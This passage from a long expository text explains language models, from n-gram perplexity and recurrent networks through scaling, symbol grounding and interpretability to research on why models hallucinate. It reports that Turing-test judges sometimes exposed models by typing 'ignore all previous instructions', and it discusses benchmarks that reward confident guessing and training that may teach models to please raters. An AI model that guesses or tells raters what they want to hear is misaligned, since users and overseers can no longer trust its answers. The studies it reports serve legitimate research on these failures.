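where P is the probability the model gives to the whole text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with a language that has only the words "red", "green" and "blue". A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on any text, as if it were always choosing among three equally likely words. Another model gives "red" 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. On the text "red red red red blue" the probability is 0.8⁴ × 0.1 = 0.041, and the perplexity is 1.89. On "blue blue blue blue red", however, the second model would score 6.6, worse than guessing evenly.

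Jurafsky and Martin trained three models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. The one that ignored context had a perplexity of 962 on new articles, the bigram model 170 and the trigram model 109. More context helps, but longer sequences soon become too rare to count reliably. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, while his vocabulary of 29,066 words allows about 844 million pairs and 7 × 10¹⁷ sequences of four. A four-word model trained on Shakespeare that has produced "It cannot be" has only seven ways to continue, and one of its sample sentences, "It cannot be but so", comes directly from *King John*.

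If "ruby slippers" never appears in its training text, a model based on word-sequence counts assigns zero probability to the phrase and to any text that contains it. Programmers can shift some probability to unseen sequences, but the crudest method, adding one to every count, reduced the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26 in one small collection of text. Better methods and more text help, but not enough. Douglas (2023), in *Large Language Models*, estimates that the whole internet contains roughly 10¹² words. Even with only twenty plausible choices for each word, there would be about 10²⁶ plausible twenty-word strings, so the internet could contain at most one in a hundred trillion of them.

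A short window also misses grammar that depends on more distant words. In "The keys to the old wooden cabinet are missing", a trigram model predicts the verb from only "wooden cabinet", which suggests "is".

### What recurrent networks learned

A neural network can predict "ruby slippers" even if the phrase never appeared in its training data, provided it has learned similar vectors for "slippers" and "shoes". In 1990 Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in simple invented sentences. With each new word, the network also received a copy of its hidden units' activity from the previous word. The training data did not label parts of speech, but when Elman grouped the network's internal patterns by similarity, nouns separated from verbs, and living things from objects.

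Elman then used sentences with relative clauses. After "boys who Mary chases", the network correctly predicted a plural verb, although "Mary" and "chases" are both singular. In these experiments, it learned the grammar only if training began with simple sentences or if Elman restricted its memory at first. In 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut reported that similar networks could learn without such a start, and sometimes learned better. In both studies, the vocabulary was about two dozen words.

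The running summary worked less well for longer sentences. If each new word leaves 80 per cent of an earlier signal, only about 1 per cent remains after twenty words. The learning signal fades in the same way as it passes back through the network. Long short-term memory (LSTM), a design from 1997, helped a great deal by adding learned gates that can protect information from being overwritten. When Tal Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM in 2016 to choose between singular and plural verbs, it was wrong less than 1 per cent of the time overall. But the error rate rose to about 18 per cent when the subject and verb were separated by four nouns that differed in number from the subject. An LSTM trained only to predict the next word made many more mistakes.

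In 2018 Rebecca Marvin and Linzen tested ordinary next-word models on pairs of sentences that differed only in the verb, such as "The farmer that the parents love swims" and "The farmer that the parents love swim". A model passes if it gives the grammatical version a higher probability. In 2019 Yoav Goldberg ran a close variant of the test on BERT, a transformer. Chance is 50 per cent:

| Between subject and verb | Word counts | LSTM | BERT | People |
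|---|---|---|---|---|
| "near the parents" | 50 | 57 | 85 | 85 |
| "that love the skater" | 50 | 56 | 84 | 88 |
| "that the parents love" | 50 | 50 | 89 | 85 |

### Attention or scale?

Attention lets the position that predicts the verb draw on "farmer" directly, no matter how many words come between them. Griffiths and colleagues cite this better handling of long-range dependencies as one reason language models succeed.

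The table doesn't prove that attention was responsible, because BERT had roughly 35 times as much training text as the LSTM and could see the words after the verb. BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 sentence pairs that Alex Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020, allows a closer comparison. It covers many kinds of grammar, with pairs such as "Whose hat should Tonya wear?", which is grammatical, and "Whose should Tonya wear hat?", which isn't. An LSTM and a transformer, each trained on roughly 100 million words of Wikipedia or somewhat less, both got about 70 per cent right. GPT-2, a transformer trained on about a hundred times as much text, got about 82 per cent, and people got 89 per cent. A model that counted five-word sequences got about 61 per cent, despite being trained on about 3 billion words.

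So at a small scale, attention gave no overall advantage on grammar, and a large amount of text was of limited use to a model that could only count. Attention helped more as texts got longer. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that LSTMs predicted early words in a passage about as well as transformers, but stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens of context, while transformers kept improving with more.

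They also found that performance improved predictably with size. A model's error, measured as the natural logarithm of its perplexity, falls as a power of its size or training data, and Douglas gives exponents between about −0.076 and −0.095. With an exponent of −0.076, a model with ten times as many weights has about 16 per cent less error if it also has enough data. For example, an error of 3.0 would fall to 2.5, which lowers the perplexity from 20 to about 12. This predictability made it reasonable to spend millions of dollars on a single training run. By Douglas's figures, the training text for OpenAI's models grew from 1 billion tokens for the first GPT in 2018 to 500 billion for GPT-3 in 2020.

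Interest in recurrent models has since revived somewhat. Mamba, a recurrent design that Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023, predicted text as well as transformers twice its size. Attention may therefore have mattered mainly because it was the first method that made training on this scale practical, rather than because fluent language requires it.

### New sentences and human judges

GPT-2 could write grammatical sentences without copying them from its training data. In 2021 Tom McCoy and colleagues compared its output with that data, and Griffiths and colleagues cite their finding that about 67 per cent of its sentences had a grammatical structure that no training sentence shared. A sentence can be new because it contains an error, as in "the dog are barking", but most of the novel sentences were grammatical. Their meaning was less reliable. GPT-2 did sometimes copy, in a few cases for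 more than 1,000 words.

Conversation is a harder test than single sentences. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports 1,023 such games, played by students and paid online participants. Each judge talked to both partners at once for up to five minutes. Some models received only useful background and a basic instruction to seem human. Others were also told to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture.

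| System | Judge chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did significantly better than the real people it competed against. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that judges weren't simply guessing. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, despite being clearly more fluent, and changing GPT-4.5's instructions doubled its score. The test therefore measures how well a system passes for a particular kind of person, which only partly depends on writing well. Judges mostly made small talk, and they more often based their verdicts on style than on knowledge or reasoning. Their verdicts tended to be more accurate when they cited a witness's ignorance, since a model has to imitate ignorance. Saying something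 bizarre or typing "ignore all previous instructions" also worked well, but few judges tried it.

### The price in data

GPT-3 was trained on thousands of times as much text as the 10 to 100 million words a human learner needs, but a model may need far less to learn grammar alone. Since 2023, the BabyLM competition has limited entrants to 10 or 100 million words of training text. Its organisers reported that the best transformers in the first round scored higher on its language tests than models trained on trillions of words. Those tests didn't require the broad knowledge that large models pick up from their extra text. Many entrants also trained their models on the same text far more times than any child hears a sentence.

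Most of the world's languages don't have trillions of written words. In 2024 Tyler Chang and colleagues measured how well multilingual transformers predicted text in many languages, using perplexity as the measure. XGLM, with 4.5 billion weights, predicted text worse than a simple bigram model in 24 per cent of its languages, and BLOOM, with 7.1 billion, did so in 43 per cent. Chang and colleagues then trained small transformers on one language each. These had lower (better) perplexity than the larger multilingual models in 98 of 204 languages, but did worse on reasoning tests. In 2025 Jaap Jumelet and colleagues tested verb agreement in 101 languages and also found weaknesses where text was scarce.

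A grammar book can partly make up for missing training text. Kalamang, a language of Indonesian New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues put a linguist's grammar of Kalamang into the prompts of language models, which could then translate the language to some extent. In 2024 Seth Aycock and colleagues found that, for the models they tested, nearly all the benefit came from the book's translated example sentences. Its explanations of the grammar hardly helped, though a symbolic system would have needed those rules.

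### What does this show about human language?

Noam Chomsky, whose work made rule-based grammar central to linguistics, has long argued that children could not learn a language from what they hear without inborn knowledge of what a language can be like. In 2023 Steven Piantadosi argued that language models refute this approach, because they learn grammar from text with no grammatical rules built in. In a *New York Times* essay the same year, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull criticised ChatGPT and similar programs. They claimed, among other things, that such programs learn languages impossible for people as easily as possible ones, whereas an inborn grammar limits what people can learn.

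In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested that claim by training small GPT-2 models on altered English, for example with the words shuffled or with a verb's ending placed exactly four words after the verb, which no known language does. The models learned these versions less well than normal English. But in 2025 Imry Ziv and colleagues tried more languages and alterations and found no consistent difference between how well models learned possible and impossible languages.

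Veres (2022), in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, argues that a network's success with English doesn't show that English works without symbolic rules. Networks also write working program code, even though people define programming languages with exactly such rules, in a notation inspired by Chomsky's. Veres concludes that these systems model a body of text rather than a language.

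His argument shows that a network's success can't rule out symbolic grammar, but it provides no evidence that people use one. Success can still undermine a claim that something is impossible without innate rules, and much of the dispute is about such claims. The gap in data matters here because a system that needs thousands of times more text than a child can't show that the child's experience is enough. BabyLM's results weaken that objection for grammar. Griffiths and colleagues take a position between the two sides, in which symbolic rules describe the problem a speaker has to solve and neural networks may describe how the brain solves it.

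In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2025) argues that only systems trained extensively on language reason well across many subjects, and he attributes this to how much language leaves out. All of *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, hardly more than thirty seconds of very poor video. He thinks the success of language models makes it plausible that language evolved partly as an aid to thought, but he leaves open how far it shapes human abilities.

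### Fluent and wrong

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), Kyle Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to use the language to do things in the world. Functional competence also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, a sense of the situation and an understanding of other people. They base the distinction partly on evidence that some people with severe damage to the brain's language areas can barely speak or understand a sentence, yet can still do arithmetic and solve logic problems. They judged that models had come close to people in formal competence but that their functional competence was patchy. They expected further progress to need more than next-word prediction, and much of the improvement in reasoning models has indeed come from separate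 training on problems with checkable answers.

Machine translation had already shown that fluent output can be inaccurate. For the ALPAC report, John Carroll had readers rate translations separately for how intelligible they were and how faithful they were to the original. The two ratings largely went together, so a reader could often recognise a bad translation by its bad English. In 2017 Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles gave the German for "Look around you" to systems trained on unrelated kinds of text. A system based on phrase counts, trained on software manuals, produced "To Schaue by itself", with a German word left in. The neural system, a recurrent network with attention, produced "Switches to paused". Another neural system, trained on translations of the Koran, produced "Take heed of your own souls", which a reader who knew no German could not have recognised as a mistranslation.

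In a small 2018 study, Marianna Martindale and Marine Carpuat tested how readers respond to such errors. Clumsy but accurate translations sharply reduced trust in a system, while smooth but inaccurate ones reduced it much less. Studies of language models have found similar effects. In 2023, Tom Hosking and colleagues found that people checking answers for factual errors noticed fewer of them when the answer sounded assertive. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length made the answers no more accurate.

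## What connects a system's words to things in the world?

Fluent text can be about the wrong person or about nobody. When a program answers that Carla's grandmother is Anna, we can ask whether "Anna" refers to anyone and whether the program reliably names the right woman, which is a matter of referential reliability. Either is possible without the other. A gossip who mixes up two neighbours still refers to real people. A vending machine reliably delivers the right drink for B4, though few people would say that B4 means anything to the machine.

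### Symbols defined by other symbols

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes, copies out the shapes the book prescribes and passes them back. His answers read like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle argued that a computer running a program like the rule book does only what the man does, so running the program can't be enough for it to understand Chinese either.

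Many critics replied that the man is only part of the system, and that the room as a whole may understand Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised the rule book and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) treats the argument less as a refutation than as the task of explaining how a system could understand Chinese when the part that handles the symbols does not.

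In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a system could have a meaning that doesn't depend on somebody reading them. He compared a symbolic program to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. This would be very hard for someone learning Chinese as a second language, although codebreakers have managed similar things because they already know a language and a good deal about the world. It looks impossible as a way to learn a first language, since every entry leads only to more symbols the learner doesn't understand.

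People can learn some words from definitions alone. Somebody who can recognise horses and stripes, for example, can learn "zebra" this way. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network of words linked by their definitions and looks for the smallest set from which all the others can be learned through definitions. In 2016 Harnad and several colleagues estimated this set at about 1 per cent of a dictionary. But the words in it have to get their meaning through the senses or from birth, and a purely symbolic program has neither source.

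Drew McDermott warned in 1976 that programmers hide this gap from themselves by choosing suggestive names. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes his complaint that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question". He advised calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believes that it understands. *Truly Part of You* (Read the Sequences) repeats another of his examples, a program that stores the statement IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). Renaming the second term gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073). The program runs exactly as before, but the statement looks far less impressive because the English reader had been supplying most of its content. The renaming test shows that a label is no evidence of whether a program understands anything.

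### Identifiers and complete lists

A hospital database fails Harnad's standard as badly as any other symbolic program, yet it can pick out the right patient very reliably. Names alone would not be enough. In 2011 the public hospital system of Harris County, Texas, reported 2,488 patients called Maria Garcia, 231 of whom shared a date of birth with another. Databases therefore give each patient a unique number. Staff, rather than the program, connect the number to the patient by printing it on her wristband and checking it before they treat her.

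Databases also rely on what the logician Raymond Reiter in 1978 called the closed-world assumption, which is that any statement not in the database is false. An airline that serves 100 cities could fly 9,900 one-way routes. If it flies 300 of them, it lists those and doesn't have to record the other 9,600. Databases also assume, as Levesque and Brachman's list of courses did, that different names stand for different things.

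Duplicate records break both assumptions. Suppose Maria Garcia registers at two clinics and becomes both p17 and p203, and a nurse records her penicillin allergy under p203. When a doctor looks up p17, the program finds no allergy listed and, correctly applying the closed-world assumption, reports that she has none. If a clerk instead gives two women the same number, the program attributes one woman's allergy to the other.

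Records also go out of date. In 2015 the inspector general of the US Social Security Administration reported that the agency's main file listed about 6.5 million people aged 112 or older with no recorded death. Researchers knew of only a few dozen people that old worldwide at the time. A program that assumed anyone without a recorded death was alive would have been wrong about nearly all of them, even where the Social Security number still identified the right person.

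### Names tied to images

Harnad's own solution was to use a connectionist network to connect symbols to things. The network receives images of horses, mules and other animals along with their names, and learns which features reliably distinguish a horse from things people might confuse with it. If the system learns to detect both horses and stripes this way, the description "horse and stripes" is also connected to things in the world, and the system could recognise a zebra the first time it sees one.

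A chain of causes links the network's "horse" unit to horses. Light from the animal sets the pixel values, and these determine the unit's activity through the learned weights. Nobody has to interpret anything along the way. The same is true of today's neural image classifiers, including transformers.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that Harnad ties words to sensory patterns, which are also internal representations, and still has to explain what makes those patterns be about horses. A causal chain is not enough, because fire causes smoke, but smoke can't misrepresent fire as a word can. If a donkey at dusk activates the "horse" unit, the donkey is also a cause of that activity, so we can call the response an error only if we have a standard for what the unit ought to respond to. The theories that Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on base this standard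 on the system's history. Training strengthened the unit's response to horses, so its function is to detect horses, and it malfunctions when it responds to the donkey. On this view, Harnad's proposal needs an addition more than a replacement, and he himself mentioned a history of interaction with objects.

### The red square and the blue circle

Harnad saw another gap. A network that only names things has an "inert taxonomy", because it can't yet combine the names into statements. Combining them is harder than it sounds. Suppose a network has one unit each for red, blue, square and circle, and adds up the features of everything in a picture:

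| | Red | Blue | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Both together** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** |
| Blue square | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Both together** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

The two pictures give the same sum, so no later layer can tell them apart. This is the binding problem. One remedy is a separate unit for each combination. Ten colours and ten shapes need 100 units, but adding ten sizes and ten textures raises that to 10,000. A unit for a combination that never occurred in training will also have learned nothing. Hummel and Heaton accept fixed units of this kind for long-term memory, but argue that reasoning also needs bindings that the network can make and undo as it goes. Binding by timing and Smolensky's tensor products are attempts to provide these. Many image networks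 also keep separate features for each region of the picture, which works until a later stage pools the regions.

CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, condenses each picture and each caption into a single vector, using a transformer to read the captions. In 2022 Tristan Thrush and colleagues tested it on sets of two pictures and two captions. The captions in each set used the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". People matched everything correctly in 85.5 per cent of the sets and CLIP in 8 per cent. Random guessing would get about 17 per cent. Some sets were also hard for other reasons, such as unusual pictures, so difficulty binding words to their roles doesn't explain the whole gap.

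### The octopus and its critics

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the grounding problem to language models trained only on text. They imagined two English speakers on separate islands who send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages, but it has never seen a coconut or anything else on land. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks for help building a coconut catapult or fending off a bear, it can't give useful answers because it doesn't know what the words refer to. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, and conclude that nobody can learn it from the expressions alone.

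The octopus argument has not held up well as a prediction about behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to requests like the islanders', and in their own version the islanders may never notice the octopus. The philosophical question remains, since a perfect imitation could still be meaningless. The argument also covers fewer systems than it did in 2020, because many models now train on images and human ratings as well as text. Bender and Koller allowed that such data could supply some meaning.

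*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) compares two cases. In the first, ants leave a trail in the sand that by chance looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, a student named Luke reads the same sentence in a very short article and sends it to a friend. Luke, unlike the ants, has said something about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, though it is false because Kurt Gödel proved the result. Luke has never met Peano, and his only substantial belief about him is true of Gödel instead. His word still refers to Peano because it comes from a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

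This argument rests on work by the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets would have believed the same things about "water", but the word would have referred to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on the other planet, because each community had been talking about its own liquid.

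A language model's training text consists of words with such histories, so the model's lack of senses is no obstacle in itself. Mandelkern and Linzen think the question is instead whether a model belongs to a community of speakers in the relevant way, and they leave it open. Belonging may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. Luke has that intention and the ants don't, but it is unclear whether a language model does. Their reply is also about whether a model's words refer, while Bender and Koller's argument is about whether a system can *learn* what words mean. A model's "Peano" might refer to Peano even if the model had learned nothing about who he was.

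Coelho Mollo and Millière examine the vectors inside a model rather than its words. They observe that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it because others told them about it. A language model is another link in that chain of testimony. But the vectors also need a function they can fail to perform, and predicting the next token gives them only a function about text. They argue that training from human feedback can supply a function about the world. If raters reward true answers, producing true answers becomes part of the model's function, and a false answer misrepresents the world. However, raters can reward only what they believe to be true, and they overlook more errors when an answer sounds assertive, so one could equally say that the model has acquired the function of satisfying raters.

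They also warn against assuming that words connect to things just because the two have the same structure. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 some colour names with numerical codes for the colours, and it could then work out codes for names it hadn't been given. It did something similar with directions on a small grid made of text, even when the experimenters had rotated the whole grid. The relations between the model's vectors evidently match those between colours and between directions. But north, east, south and west have the same relations after a quarter turn, so the pattern alone can't determine which way is north. Coelho Mollo and Millière think causes and history determine it.

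Neither reply implies that a system is reliable. Luke's message refers successfully but is false, and Coelho Mollo and Millière state that accuracy is irrelevant to whether a system is grounded. The appeal to history also works only for words that people have already used. If a model combines a plausible surname with a plausible title that nobody has ever used, no chain of speakers connects that title to a book.

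### Tags and familiar names inside a transformer

To name the right thing reliably, a model has to keep track of which description belongs to which name, and it should respond differently to a name it has no information about. Researchers have looked for both abilities inside transformers. Detecting information in a model doesn't show that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner point out that if someone throws block letters into a pond, an instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of it. Researchers therefore change the model's internal vectors and see whether its answers change.

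In 2023 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt studied how language models link names to places in texts like "Alice lives in the capital city of France. Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand." They found that the models add matching vectors, which work like tags, to "Alice" and "France", and a different pair to "Bob" and "Thailand". When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the tags on the names, the models answered as if Alice lived in Bangkok. So these transformers had learned to make temporary bindings, although nobody had designed a way for them to do it. But in 2025 Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models partly look up such pairs by their position in a list, and that this becomes unreliable in the middle of long lists, where the models rely more on other cues.

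Models also have internal signals for whether a name is familiar. In 2024 Javier Ferrando and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 2 models with a tool that breaks internal vectors into simpler components. Some components were active for films, songs, cities and athletes that the model knew about, and others were active for those it didn't. Strengthening the "unknown" component made the model decline questions about well-known names, while strengthening the "known" one made it invent facts about unknown names it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

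Anthropic reported a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. The model declined to answer by default, but components for familiar names suppressed that default. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name they had made up, the model answered that it didn't know. When they activated the components for familiar names, it answered that he plays chess. The mechanism can also fail without such intervention. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. The researchers suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the default, even though the model could not recall any of his papers.

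## Why do language models invent facts and sources?

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact. In May 2025 a group of researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn. When the researchers asked three popular models for the title of his doctoral dissertation, each gave a different incorrect title that would have been plausible for a computer scientist.

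Some hallucinations repeat false statements from the training text. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model would invent facts even if it were trained only on true statements, and that the usual tests reward it for guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument and adds experiments.

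### Writing is at least as hard as judging

The first part of the argument shows that a model can't reliably produce true statements about a subject unless it can also tell true statements from false ones:

1. Take all the plausible statements on some subject, and divide them into V valid ones and E errors.
2. Set a test that is half valid statements from the training text and half errors picked at random. The task is to say which is which.
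3. Use the language model as the judge. If it gives a statement a probability above 1/E, count that as the verdict "valid", and otherwise as "error".
4. Suppose the judge accepts a false statement. The model then gives that statement a probability above 1/E, so it will sometimes write it. Each error makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so the model writes this one at least twice as often as it comes up in the test.
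5. Suppose instead that the judge rejects true statements. A calibrated model gives all the statements below the threshold, taken together, the same probability as the training text does. Each true one gets at most 1/E, and there are few true ones compared with false ones, so most of this probability goes to false statements.

Adding up both kinds of mistake gives

```
error rate  ≥  2 × (misjudgement rate) − V/E − δ
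```

where δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. Ordinary next-token training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, nothing in that text favours one date over another, so the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong, which sets the threshold at 1/364. Every date falls just below it, so the judge rejects them all, including the right one. It therefore misjudges all the valid statements in the test and none of the errors, a misjudgement rate of one half. The formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7 per cent.

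Spelling is different because it follows patterns. A good model can tell "greetings" from "greatings", so the misjudgement rate is close to zero and the formula no longer implies any errors. This fits the observation that language models invent dates far more often than they misspell words.

The proof covers any system that learns to match the probabilities of a body of text, whether or not it uses attention or predicts one token at a time. The older recurrent networks would therefore have had the same problem. Transformers have made it more serious because people now ask them factual questions and get fluent answers.

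### Facts that appear only once

A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how many facts are missing from the training text. Suppose a birdwatcher has made 100 sightings, and 20 of them were of species she saw only once. The chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is then about 20 per cent. This is because any of the 100 sightings could have come last, and it would then have been of a new species only if she saw that species just once, which is true of 20 of them.

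Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this method to facts in training text, and the later papers extended it to questions and to the answer "I don't know". For facts that follow no pattern, they prove that with a probability of at least 99 per cent

```
error rate  ≥  s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ
```

Here N is the number of training statements of the relevant kind, s is the share of them that give a fact found nowhere else in the text, and E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question. Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday, perhaps in an obituary:

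```
s                             0.200
2/364                         0.005
(35 + 6 × 18.4) / 10,000      0.015
error rate  ≥  0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ  =  0.180 − δ
```

If the model is calibrated, it will get at least 18 per cent of birthday questions wrong. The predicted errors are mainly about people whose birthdays never appeared in its training data. The number of birthdays that appeared once is used only to estimate how many such people there are.

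The result assumes that questions about a fact come up about as often as the fact does in the training text, and that each fact can be stated in only one way. It also needs a lot of data. With 10,000 statements instead of 100 million, the third term is about 0.9 and the formula is uninformative. The formula is also uninformative about the capitals of countries, which appear repeatedly in the text and which models rarely get wrong. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the link between hallucination and facts that appear only once.

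### Why models invent references

Rarity in the training text doesn't explain invented book and article titles well. Authors and journals publicise their work, so most titles should appear in the text many times, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is how the model stores titles, and that a database filled from the same text would be more reliable.

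A language model produces a title token by token, whereas a database stores it whole. If a title has eight tokens and the model has a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right, it will get the whole title right only 43 per cent of the time. The wrong titles may still look plausible. The familiar-name mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which let the model credit Andrej Karpathy with somebody else's paper, can also produce false citations.

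Other errors come from a poor fit between the model and the task. Trigram models made grammatical mistakes because they predicted each word from only the previous two. More recently, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials. It receives the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out first and correctly counted one.

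### Why guessing pays

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucinations, and this helps. Kalai and colleagues argue that it would help more if the most popular tests didn't reward guessing. These tests usually give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model that guesses random dates for 1,000 birthdays it doesn't know will get about three right and 997 wrong, and it will rank above a model that answers "I don't know" every time.

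If each wrong answer costs L points, the expected score of a guess is p − L(1 − p). This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L):

| Cost of a wrong answer | Guess that is 60% likely to be right | Guess that is 80% likely to be right | "I don't know" | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 75% |
| 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 90% |

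Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, admitting ignorance could score lower than giving a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

The effect on rankings shows up in SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues gave it to two OpenAI models, first in the ordinary way and then with an instruction that wrong answers cost nothing, so the model should make its best guess. The results are in per cent:

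| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

On the ordinary test, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, even though it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower score on the ordinary test came from leaving more questions unanswered.

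They therefore propose that every test question should state the penalty for a wrong answer. To test the effect, they tried a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28 to 9 per cent, but also right answers from 71 to 61 per cent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the questions stated the scoring, the safeguard improved the score of all four models at every penalty, including zero.

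But the same experiment suggests that stating the penalty isn't enough. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points and the models were told this, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered. Either they overestimated their chances of being right or they didn't act on the penalty.

It is also hard to tell how much scoring contributes to hallucination in current models. OpenAI concedes in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, that tests don't directly cause hallucinations. Tests affect them indirectly, because developers choose data, methods and models partly by test scores. OpenAI nevertheless released GPT-5-mini, which scores lower than its predecessor on SimpleQA accuracy, so developers can resist the incentive to raise scores if they care enough about errors.

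### Is hallucination inevitable?

The title of Kalai and Vempala's 2023 paper, "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", limits the claim to calibrated models, which match their training text. People seldom write "I don't know" in encyclopaedias and news reports. If further training makes a model produce that phrase much more often, the model no longer matches the text, δ is large, and the formula no longer guarantees any errors. The proof therefore applies to models straight after pretraining, which few people use directly.

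Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for such models. They give the example of a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers. It can answer "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3 + 8", and it outputs "I don't know" for everything else, so it never hallucinates if its list is correct.

That program would be of little use as an assistant, however. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones. Abstaining removes every error only if the model abstains whenever there is any doubt. If a model answers only when its confidence is at least 90 per cent, and that confidence is accurate, up to one answer in ten may still be wrong. Developers would have to give up many correct answers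 to eliminate hallucination, but they can reduce it a great deal by training models to detect when their answers are likely to be wrong.

### Knowing more and inventing more

The company Artificial Analysis runs a test that does penalise wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which came out in October 2026, asks difficult factual questions about business, health, law, science, software and the humanities. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not right, including partial answers and refusals. The table also has GPT-5.5's results from April 2026, when Artificial Analysis used an earlier set of questions. Some of the figures, in per cent except for the net score, follow from the published ones by arithmetic:

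| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (earlier questions) | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 | 86 |
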